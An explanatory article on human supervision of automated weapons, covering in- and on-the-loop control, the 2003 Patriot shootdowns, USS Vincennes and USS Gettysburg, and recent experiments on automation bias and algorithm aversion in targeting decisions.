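# Human supervision of weapons: how adversaries exploit it and how to make it effective

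## What does it mean for a person to supervise a weapon?

A person supervises a weapon when a computer does some of the work of finding, tracking or attacking a target, while the person sets the task, watches it run, and either approves each attack or can stop it. Air defence crews have worked this way for more than forty years. Many drone operators now do too, as do staff officers who receive target lists from software. Governments tend to present the person as the safeguard against the computer's errors, someone who can refuse an attack if the computer mistakes an airliner for a bomber. How well the person can do this depends on how much time and information they have, and also on the enemy, who may gain a good deal if a mistaken attack goes ahead.

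### From steering to supervising

Engineers use the term supervisory control for an arrangement in which a computer runs a process and a person sets goals, watches, and intervenes when needed. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first developed the concept for spacecraft. A signal to a distant craft can take minutes or hours to arrive, so a controller on the ground cannot steer in real time. According to *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army primer on air defence (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), Sheridan proposed splitting control between the people on the ground and the systems on board. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) applied the idea to remotely operated underwater vehicles and set out a ten-step scale of automation, ranging from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores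 the operator.

By 1983, when the US National Research Council held a workshop on the subject, power plants, aircraft and military command systems all had supervisors of this kind. The workshop's report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), conceded that engineers were still "neophytes" at designing systems that a person "nominally directs and oversees".

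Under manual control, an operator moves the controls and sees the result, or at least a direct reading of it. Under supervisory control, the operator gives instructions to a computer, which directs the process and sends back information about it. As a result, a person supervising a weapon often has never seen the target and knows about it only from the machine's output, which they are supposed to check.

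Air defence shows how the job changed. Gun crews found aircraft by eye and ear, and fired at whatever threatened them. This became impractical with long-range bombers and costly missiles, because commanders wanted the best-placed unit to fire just one or two missiles at each attacker. From the late 1950s, American forces introduced computer systems to manage this. One of them, Missile Minder, recommended which unit should engage which threat. The Patriot missile system, introduced in the early 1980s, had the decision logic built into the weapon. Operators could then handle more threats, and do so faster. Hawley and colleagues describe how operators also spent less time fighting individual aircraft and more time managing a pool of resources.

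Missile Minder's recommendations are an early example of a decision support system, meaning software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. The software does not launch anything itself. Somebody has to accept its recommendation and order an attack, perhaps with a weapon that has little or no computing of its own. A weapon with its own engagement logic can go from recommendation to launch in one step, and the supervisor has to act during that step. In practice, the line between decision support systems and weapons is blurred. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs autonomy in American weapons, covers only weapon systems. But *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) counts the sensor, the targeting process and the communications links as parts of a weapon system,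 along with the munition. By that definition, targeting software could well be part of the weapon system.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion instead uses the term "loop" for the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a person in the loop and those without, but weapons need finer categories than these two.

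The American TOW, a wire-guided anti-tank missile, is under manual control because the gunner guides it until it hits. With a person in the loop, the weapon does not attack unless that person approves. For example, the gunner of a fire-and-forget missile such as the Javelin picks the tank and launches, and the missile then guides itself to the target. With a person on the loop, the weapon attacks unless the person stops it, as Patriot does in its automatic mode. Patriot also has a semi-automatic mode that waits for approval. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) calls waiting for approval "management by consent" and the veto "management by exception". Under full autonomy, or "out of the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for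 enemy radars and destroys them without further orders.

Militaries put people on the loop mainly because some attacks arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had defensive systems with an on-the-loop mode, to protect bases and vehicles from attacks with little warning.

The Pentagon's categories are semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous, which correspond only roughly to in, on and out of the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), written after the White House had ordered an update of the directive, shows how hard they are to apply. The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator must make the final decision on each attack. The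 same drone can therefore be semi-autonomous or operator-supervised, depending on how its owner chooses to run it. An operator's approval can also become outdated. The directive lets an operator approve a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. If a swarm of drones is sent after a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, the tanks may have scattered by the time it arrives. If the drones then hunt them down one by one, it is far from clear that the person who approved the group is still in the loop.

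DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would drop the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" altogether. Which one applies depends on which process is meant. A driver who uses adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car in front. A more serious complaint is that "in the loop" sets no minimum for how much the person must do. Somebody who studies a target for an hour is in the loop, and so is somebody who presses "approve" every few seconds. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a person in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite such a requirement. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate".

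### Sharkey's five levels

In *Staying in the loop*, Noel Sharkey (2016) tried to replace talk of autonomy with a scale of human control, adapted from research on supervisory control. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* sets out the scale for governments and gives a verdict on each level. The third column below follows from the scale's definitions but is not part of the original.

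| Level | Who does what | If the person does nothing | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | No attack | The ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | No attack | Could be acceptable, if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | No attack | Unacceptable |
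| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto | Attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a person | Attack | Unacceptable |

Level 3 puts a person in the loop in the strict sense, and many governments would regard it as adequate. Sharkey rejects it on psychological grounds, as part of a wider case for prohibition. People reason either quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately, and under pressure they rely on quick reasoning. They then settle on one reading of a scene and suppress doubt about it. In Sharkey's example, an observer sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck and mistakes the rakes for rifles. If a computer has already labelled the truck a target, the observer has even less reason to check.

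Psychologists use the term automation bias for following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. It often follows a visible failure, and Hawley and colleagues cite experiments in which trust recovered slowly after the automation failed. Calibrated trust lies between the two and means relying on a machine as much as its reliability in the situation at hand justifies.

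Vigilance is the ability to keep watching a source of information when little is happening. Even highly motivated people struggle to do this for more than about half an hour. Situation awareness is noticing the relevant things, understanding what they mean, and foreseeing what they will do next. An operator can do the first without the others, for example by seeing every symbol on the screen without realizing that one is about to turn back.

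The levels are an incomplete measure of safety because they describe who acts and when, but not the circumstances in which the person decides. An officer at level 3 who has an hour and a second source of information may catch errors that an officer at level 2 with twenty seconds and a ranked list would miss. Sharkey partly concedes this by making level 2 depend on time and attention. It seems better to ask about those circumstances directly.

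### Four conditions for stopping a wrong attack

To stop a weapon from attacking something it should not, a supervisor needs enough time to reach a judgement. They also need independent evidence, meaning information about the target that does not come from the sensor or software that made the mistake. They must be ready to overrule the weapon, and the stop command must reach it.

This is a working checklist with no official standing. Existing lists are broader. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) call for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that an attack is lawful, and a tested weapon and trained crew so that the weapon can be controlled. Sharkey also lists requirements. The four conditions here cover only whether a wrong attack would be stopped, and leave out lawfulness.

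Because all four must hold, their probabilities multiply. Write T for enough time, E for independent evidence, R for readiness to overrule and C for a command that gets through. Then

P(stop) = P(T) × P(E given T) × P(R given T and E) × P(C given T, E and R).

Suppose the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, which are invented but not pessimistic figures. Of 1,000 wrong attacks, 900 leave the supervisor enough time. In 720 of those the supervisor also has independent evidence, in 648 they are also ready to act on it, and in about 616 the command also arrives and stops the attack. The remaining 38% or so go ahead, even though no part of the system looks badly broken.

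The same arithmetic favours an attacker. Cutting the chance of independent evidence from 0.8 to 0.1, with the other three conditions unchanged, lowers the total to about 8%. A defender who makes the evidence perfect raises it only to 77%, because the other three conditions can still fail. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so an attacker can target whichever condition is easiest to spoil, while the defender has to protect all four.

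Supervision is effective if it stops a large share of wrong attacks in time, including when an enemy interferes. It is nominal if a person is present and formally responsible but rarely changes the outcome. A crew that stops 62% of wrong attacks makes a real difference, whether or not that is enough for the weapon in question, while one that stops 8% is almost nominal. An inspector would find the same person, console and button in both cases, so knowing that there is "a human in the loop" is little help in judging whether supervision is effective.

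The model is crude. It can underestimate the loss when weakening one condition also weakens another. An enemy who shortens the time available, for example, will usually also reduce the chance of finding a second source. The model can also underestimate how many wrong attacks are stopped, because a supervisor may veto one on a hunch, without evidence. And it leaves out the harm done by too much caution, since a crew that refused every attack would stop all the wrong ones but lose whatever it was defending. The Department of Defense makes the same point in its directive, specifying that reducing failures to an acceptable level does not mean "never engaging targets".

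The fourth condition also depends on whether the person is in the loop or on the loop. With a person on the loop, the attack goes ahead if the signal is lost, whereas with a person in the loop, nothing happens if the signal is lost before approval. A supervisor in the loop can therefore stop the attack by not responding, unless an enemy can forge the approval. Once the weapon is in flight, calling it off requires a working link in either case.

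### One engagement, from sensor to weapon

An engagement is one attack by a weapon on one target. An air defence battery might have its operator on the loop while a friendly aircraft returns to base.

The battery's radar detects the aircraft. The enemy can interfere by jamming the radar with noise, sending up decoys, or spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals). The natural defence is a second sensor of a different kind, because one trick is less likely to fool both.

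Software then joins the radar returns into a track and, in this case, wrongly classifies it as hostile. An enemy may have caused the error by feeding the software misleading inputs, or much earlier, through a cyber-attack or by infiltrating the supply chain. The Department of Defense lists these among the causes of weapon failure. It responds by testing systems against adversaries who adapt and making sure engineers can reprogram the algorithms quickly.

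The display now marks the track as hostile. At this point the enemy's best tool is saturation, which means presenting more targets or alarms than the defenders can handle in time. The doubtful track is still on the screen, but among dozens of others. A display that highlights doubtful classifications gives the operator some chance of spending the available seconds on the right track.

An enemy can also exploit a weapon's operators without hacking anything. It can provoke false alarms until the crew stops believing its equipment, or take advantage of a crew that no longer checks the machine after seeing it be right for months. Training crews on the specific ways the system fails is the main protection against both.

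If the operator decides to stop the attack, the command travels over a link to the launcher or to a missile already in the air. An enemy can jam a radio link or try to take it over. Encryption and authentication make a takeover harder but don't prevent jamming, so designers must also decide in advance what the weapon does when it receives no signal. American policy covers part of this. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request further input from the operator.

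Finally, adversaries can exploit the weapon itself. A missile with its own seeker can follow a decoy to something the operator never saw. Tight limits on where and how long the missile may search reduce the number of wrong targets it can find. A munition that somebody tampered with in storage may not respond to a stop command, even if it receives the command. Anti-tamper hardware helps with this problem.

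## Why did supervision of the Patriot missile system fail in 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Both times, crews were on duty partly to prevent such mistakes. The case is probably the best-documented failure of weapon supervision, partly because John Hawley, the engineering psychologist who led the Army's study of the crews' performance, had been warning about Patriot since 1992.

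### A mode designed for nuclear war

Patriot's operators are in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. In both modes they can abort a missile in flight. Hawley (2017) recalls in *Patriot Wars* that an engineer at the main contractor told him the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s.

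Safeguard was designed to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once a person authorized it to start, the computer controlled the battle. This made sense because few friendly aircraft could get in the way and missing a warhead would be far worse than wasting a shot. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during the 30 days of the campaign. If the computer had mislabelled one sortie in 10,000 as an incoming missile, a hypothetical rate, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and roughly three in ten of its missile warnings would have been for friendly aircraft. With one error per 1,000 sorties, the share would have been about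 eight in ten, though neither error rate would have mattered much for Safeguard.

Hawley describes Patriot's engagement logic as "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. A crew can compensate if it can intervene at what Hawley calls "decision leverage points", for instance to hold fire on one doubtful track while the computer deals with the rest. Automatic mode had few of these points, so a crew could do little except let the computer continue or stop it.

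When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it knew that automatic mode was risky and told units not to use it. In a letter to Armed Forces Journal, *Controlling armed robots* (2011), Hawley says that this policy lasted until the 1991 Gulf War, when crews faced ballistic missiles that left too little time to approve each shot. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses, and the Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war. It then used less experienced crews and trained them less, even though tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks.

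### The Tornado

According to the British Ministry of Defence's official report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried the track using identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a friendly aircraft automatically answers a coded radio signal. They received no answer, so they launched in self-defence, killing both airmen instantly.

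Several things had already gone wrong before the symbol appeared. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and no warning light alerted the crew. The Patriot battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to cover types from all over the world, and the Tornado fit it while coming in to land.

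The crew had about a minute to decide. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado changed course. But Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. In terms of the four conditions, the crew had a little time, almost no independent evidence, and a good deal of training that discouraged them from overruling the machine.

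It is not entirely clear which mode the battery was in. The Ministry of Defence says the crew decided to launch, while Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the habit of relying on automatic mode. The mode may not have mattered much, because a crew with a minute to decide, a hostile symbol and no contrary evidence will probably approve the same attack that it would have failed to veto in automatic mode. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If so, the rules allowed the crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft that was behaving normally.

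### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted an additional check before any launch. Instead of leaving automatic mode, units put their launchers on standby. The computer kept selecting targets but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This safeguard depended on everyone remembering that returning a launcher to ready would now allow the computer to fire.

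On 2 April, by Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who oversaw several batteries, wanted to prepare for an attack and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the computer expected a target, it switched on its own seeker. Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 was nearby, returning to its carrier. The interceptor hit it and killed White.

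Central Command gave a different account in a summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that account, a battery mistook the real jet for a missile and alerted the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, so did a second battery closer to the front. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Soldiers also broke standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, though Central Command did not explain how.

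These accounts differ on whether the radar track began with an aircraft or with nothing, and on whether anyone meant to fire. The Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents. Hawley's version seems more useful because it explains how people could see a ballistic missile where there was only a much slower jet, which Central Command did not explain, but it is one expert's retelling 14 years later. In either version, agreement between batteries was weak evidence, because if the same interference affected two radars, the second added almost nothing to the first.

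### Blaming the director or the system

An Army board of inquiry concluded that there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch, and it recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought this was unfair and an obvious case of hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

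Hawley became involved in 2004, when Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air defence branch, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley reports the study's finding that designers had automated every function they could and left the operators to monitor the process and override it when it failed, a job that people do badly. The crews trusted the system without question. Their training was mostly rote drills, and the Army board complained of "blind faith in technology".

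Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. This can be true even in semi-automatic mode. If operators approve whatever the computer proposes because they don't know when it is likely to be wrong, their supervision is nominal and their approval only adds a delay.

Two pieces of evidence strongly support Hawley's account. Hawley's 1992 working paper anticipated these problems so well that a senior member of the Army's investigating team said it had "predicted everything". Other crews also kept making similar mistakes in tests of Patriot software after 2003, especially when events departed from the script. If many crews make the same error, punishing one director will not prevent it.

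Parts of the diagnosis fit the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one, though. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the track, checked it for IFF and acted within a minute, and the British board described them as fully trained. Better vigilance would not have helped much when the display was wrong and they had no other source of information, but training them to expect false alarms might have.

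The Army board also had a reasonable argument, since aborting a shot at a missile that wasn't there would have wasted only an interceptor. But before the interceptor arrived, the director had to realise that an order to get ready had started an attack, and then doubt a track that others had apparently confirmed. A reprimand makes sense only if another competent director would probably have managed this, and nothing in the public record suggests so.

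The use of automatic mode was partly justified. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or casualties. The Defense Science Board called this a substantial success and accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks requires a largely automatic system. It still recommended more operator control, because missiles had been rare in Iraq and friendly aircraft extremely common. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly approve each engagement.

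### USS Vincennes and the opposite mistake

Teaching crews to trust their machines less is not enough, because crews can also make fatal mistakes when the machine is right. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, although the ship's Aegis system was tracking the airliner correctly. Aegis combines radar, computers and displays to help a crew follow many targets at once. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), the data it collected were accurate.

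The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. An operator queried its IFF and got a military code, so the crew labelled it an F-14 fighter. But the operator had left the range setting on the airfield, and may well have picked up a different aircraft. When the airliner was 12 to 15 nautical miles away, another crew member reported that it was descending, as if to attack, although it was actually climbing. Three colleagues agreed with the report, though perhaps not independently. The captain first heard the report 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

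The crew of the Vincennes misread or misheard the aircraft's altitude during a gun battle, and the error then spread by word of mouth. Writers sometimes present this as a crew overriding a correct machine, but nobody on board seems to have looked at the right altitude and rejected it. The displays made the mistake easier to make. The captain's large screen did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and after the shootdown Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that the Navy look into adding that information.

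Crowe doubted that the altitude error was decisive, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield and had not answered warnings, and the captain had less than five minutes to decide. Crowe was not a neutral judge, since he had himself announced that the airliner was diving at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. But he may have been right, because an aircraft at the airliner's true height could still have attacked the ship. Correcting the altitude would have given the captain one good reason to wait, but he would still have had several reasons to fire.

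The Patriot crews and the crew of the Vincennes both lacked a quick way to compare what they believed with a source that did not share the error. An extra approval step would not have given the Patriot crews a reason to doubt their computer, or made the Vincennes crew check theirs again.

### USS Gettysburg and the losses of 2026

The cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, made a similar mistake in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. It was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from Houthi missiles and drones when it fired at two F/A-18s coming back to land. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile hit. The missile fired at the other jet passed a plane length or two behind it.

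*Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation, describes how a ship engaged friendly jets as cruise missiles. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, and the IFF system had been failing for weeks. The sailors on watch believed that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed, so they tagged the jets as "unknown". As with the Tornado, a missing IFF reply caused by a fault looked the same as a missing reply from an enemy aircraft.

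Attempts to stop the firing also failed. A lawyer with the carrier group noticed friendly symbols on a supposed missile, and somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg had fired both missiles within about a minute, so an order could have saved the second jet only if it came almost at once. People ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

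The investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, 2025). They also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology and not voicing concerns. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), cites a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", the naval term for subordinates speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.

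The case against the captain looks stronger than the Army's case against the tactical director. The captain chose to fire, and the investigators judged that the information available on the ship, taken as a whole, weighed against firing. But the Navy redacted much of the report, so outsiders cannot check this. The Navy also admitted that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, so a better captain might have saved those two jets but would not have removed the fault from other ships. It has since spent more than $55 million on fixing Aegis.

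Two friendly-fire incidents in 2026 add little so far, because neither looks like a failure by a crew supervising an automated air defence system. On 2 March, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses", but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was suspected. On 4 December, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026).

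### From accident to attack

The false track, the missing IFF reply and the missing communications were all accidents, but an enemy could try to cause each of them on purpose. Spoofing can create false tracks, and jamming can block IFF replies and radio calls. The attacker would not need to break into the weapon's computer, because wrong information was enough to make Patriot fire in 2003.

An attacker also needs less luck. A Patriot shot down the F/A-18 because three unlikely things happened together: a false track, a misunderstood order and a friendly aircraft close to where the interceptor was searching. Suppose each had a one in 100 chance of happening in a given hour, independently of the others. All three would then coincide once in a million hours. An enemy who could produce the false track at will, and choose an hour when the sky was full of returning aircraft, would need only the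 misunderstood order, at odds of one in 100. These numbers are invented, and real attacks are harder than they suggest. Accidental interference has to resemble a missile only once in thousands of hours of operation, whereas an attacker must produce a convincing false track at a chosen moment, using a transmitter that the defenders may locate.

After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile hits, so the order in effect stopped Patriot from defending against them. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. An enemy who provoked one or two such shootdowns could hope to prompt the same restriction, as well as destroy the aircraft, and then launch its missiles.

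Many precautions against accidents would also make such an attack harder. After the Tornado was shot down, the Ministry of Defence accepted recommendations that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning work for every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would give Patriot crews a clue to an aircraft's identity that needs no radio reply and that an enemy cannot jam. But flying in a corridor doesn't prove that an aircraft is friendly. As Crowe remarked about the Vincennes, an attacker might fly along an air corridor precisely because it confuses the target.

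## Do operators trust the machine too much or too little?

The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their computer too much, as the US Army had trained them to do. This may have been a problem with one weapon and its training, or most people may trust a computer too much when it identifies a target for them. Since 2022 researchers have tested this on thousands of people, and the results seem to conflict. In one laboratory experiment, people reversed most of the decisions that a robot contradicted, although its advice was random. In Israel, soldiers approved strikes less readily when the intelligence came from software than when it came from human analysts. Much of the conflict disappears after accounting for what participants could check for themselves and how the researchers counted mistakes.

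### How often people follow wrong advice

Some of the early evidence came from Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot who studied software for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. She warned in 2004 that once a computer proposes a solution, people tend not to look for evidence against it, and that time pressure can make this worse.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) point out in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that later studies of automation bias mostly used small American samples and seldom involved military tasks. In 2022 they ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's, practised five times with feedback, and then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more. After most answers, an adviser gave an opinion and participants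 could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. It randomized whether the advice was right.

People switched in 23% of cases. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a little more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they know.

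But switching isn't necessarily automation bias, because about half of the advice was right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The curve therefore shows who relied on the machine, but not who relied on it too much. Better evidence comes from the people who did badly in practice. When those with the least AI background changed a right or wrong answer on an algorithm's advice, the change was an improvement about half the time. For those with the most, it was an improvement nearly 70% of the time.

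Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment for *What is Human in Judgment* with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were about the same age and had also been to university. The paper's text gives switching rates of 6.5% for the cadets and 11.6% for the comparison group, but its tables give 14% and 23%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In both sets of figures, the cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the comparison group.

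To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages seem low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, cadets followed its advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public an estimated 18.2%.

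Even those figures understate how persuasive the advice was, because with only two possible answers, wrong advice could mislead only people who started with the right one. If participants were as accurate in these rounds as during practice, when cadets got 77% right and the public 52%, cadets who started with the right answer switched after wrong advice about one time in nine, and the public about one time in three.

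It is not clear what protected the cadets. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training with AI, but admit they cannot prove it. The cadets did know more about AI, but AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for group, and neither did practice scores. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public, when many more people had seen a chatbot make things up.

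The largest effects come from a laboratory study by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In the first of two experiments, 135 people watched a series of eight images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which it had been. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. It agreed or disagreed with their first answer at random.

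When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. In 62% of these cases, their decision about the missile also went against their first identification. When the robot agreed, confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale among people who kept their answer, although the agreement carried no information. For a weapons crew, this added confidence could matter as much as the reversals, because an operator who has made a mistake may be less likely to check again if the computer happens to agree.

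The gap between Holbrook's 58% switching rate and Horowitz and Kahn's 23% is smaller than it looks, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only the cases in which the robot disagreed, whereas Horowitz and Kahn counted every case in which a participant received advice. Random advice on a question with two answers should contradict people about half the time, so if nearly all switches followed a disagreement, 23% of all cases would be about 46% of disagreements.

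### How often people reject good advice

Kahn and colleagues report that aversion was far more common than automation bias, at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures seem too high. Cadets must have received correct advice in roughly half of their 516 trials, or about 258, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 cases of aversion. Cadets would then have rejected correct advice almost nine times out of ten, even though they usually knew the answer. The most likely explanation is that the count includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

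The Israeli evidence is stronger, mainly because the participants were military personnel and the system resembled a real one. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments with a close replica of an AI decision support system for targeting. The 2,015 participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract reprinted in Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), by the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, discusses what appears to be the same work. It reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, and that there was no sign of automation bias. Shereshevsky does not give the size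 of the gap and warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

This is good evidence that these soldiers did not defer to a computer more than to a colleague, but weaker evidence that they would catch a computer's mistakes. Suppose an officer approves 90% of the targets that analysts propose and 80% of those that software proposes. The officer is averse to the software by this measure, but may still approve most of its wrong targets. To rule that out, researchers have to include recommendations they know to be wrong and count how many of them participants approve.

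In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian team (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) put trainee officers in the role of a gunner protecting a reconnaissance party from 500 metres away. The trainees watched short film clips in which a stranger appeared and took out either a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera, then decided whether to shoot. Some clips had a correct label of the kind an AI system would produce, some had a wrong one and some had none. The first round used clear footage and had 54 participants, and the second used blurred footage and had 27.

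The labels made no significant difference in either round. On blurred footage, trainees decided correctly 69% of the time with correct labels, 72% with wrong labels and 67% with none. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first wrong one. In an article on the project, the Australian Army Research Centre concludes that researchers should stop assuming that people always give a computer's output at least some weight.

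That seems right, but the labels were wrong as often as they were correct, so a trainee who stopped trusting them had judged them about right and was not really showing algorithm aversion. The study was also small. Trainees made only 108 decisions with each type of label on blurred footage, so an effect smaller than about 12 percentage points would probably not have been statistically significant. A bias as large as the one among West Point cadets could have gone unnoticed.

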